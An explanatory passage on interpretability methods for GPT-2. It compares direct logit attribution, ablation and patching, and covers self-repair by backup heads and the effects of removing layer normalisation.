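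Removing normalisation makes DLA exact only for the last step of the computation. Backup heads can still take over, neurons can still stop erasing, and the softmax can still redistribute attention. Baroni and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of swapping one activation for another. On 480 name-task prompts, the method was no more accurate without normalisation, which many researchers had blamed for its errors. Other non-linear parts of the model must cause most of the error.

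The altered models are also more confident in their predictions than the originals, partly because some neurons in GPT-2 act through normalisation. Three neurons in GPT-2 medium's last MLP layer write large vectors that change all logits by nearly the same amount. This has almost no direct effect on the gaps between tokens, but it makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks every gap and the model becomes less certain. Ablating these neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. DLA on logit differences would have shown almost no effect from them in either model.

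### Which question each measure answers

A component's direct effect is its contribution to a logit on a particular run, with everything else as it was. Ablation compares that run with one in which the component is missing and the rest of the model's activations have changed in response. This is why a name mover in GPT-2 small can contribute a great deal to the correct name's logit even though the model can do almost as well without it.

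An end-to-end OV circuit describes what a head writes directly to the logits when it attends to a token. A small drop after ablation is therefore no evidence against the table, and a large drop doesn't confirm it, because the head may affect the logits through later layers. A fair test measures the head's actual output with the normalisation factor held fixed. Only an intervention can show whether the model needs the head, and removing heads one at a time may still give the wrong answer. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner still dies if one soldier holds fire, so testing each soldier separately would suggest that neither was responsible.

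Whether to remove components separately or together depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the plan is to delete a single head, removing it alone measures the effect, including all the compensation. Explaining how the model produces a name requires removing the name movers and their backups together.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation understates their effects. Heads near the cut-off may be misclassified, however. They are more worried that ablation puts a model into states that no text could produce, where some apparent compensation may be an accident. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most, and either freezing the normalisation factor or using path patching.
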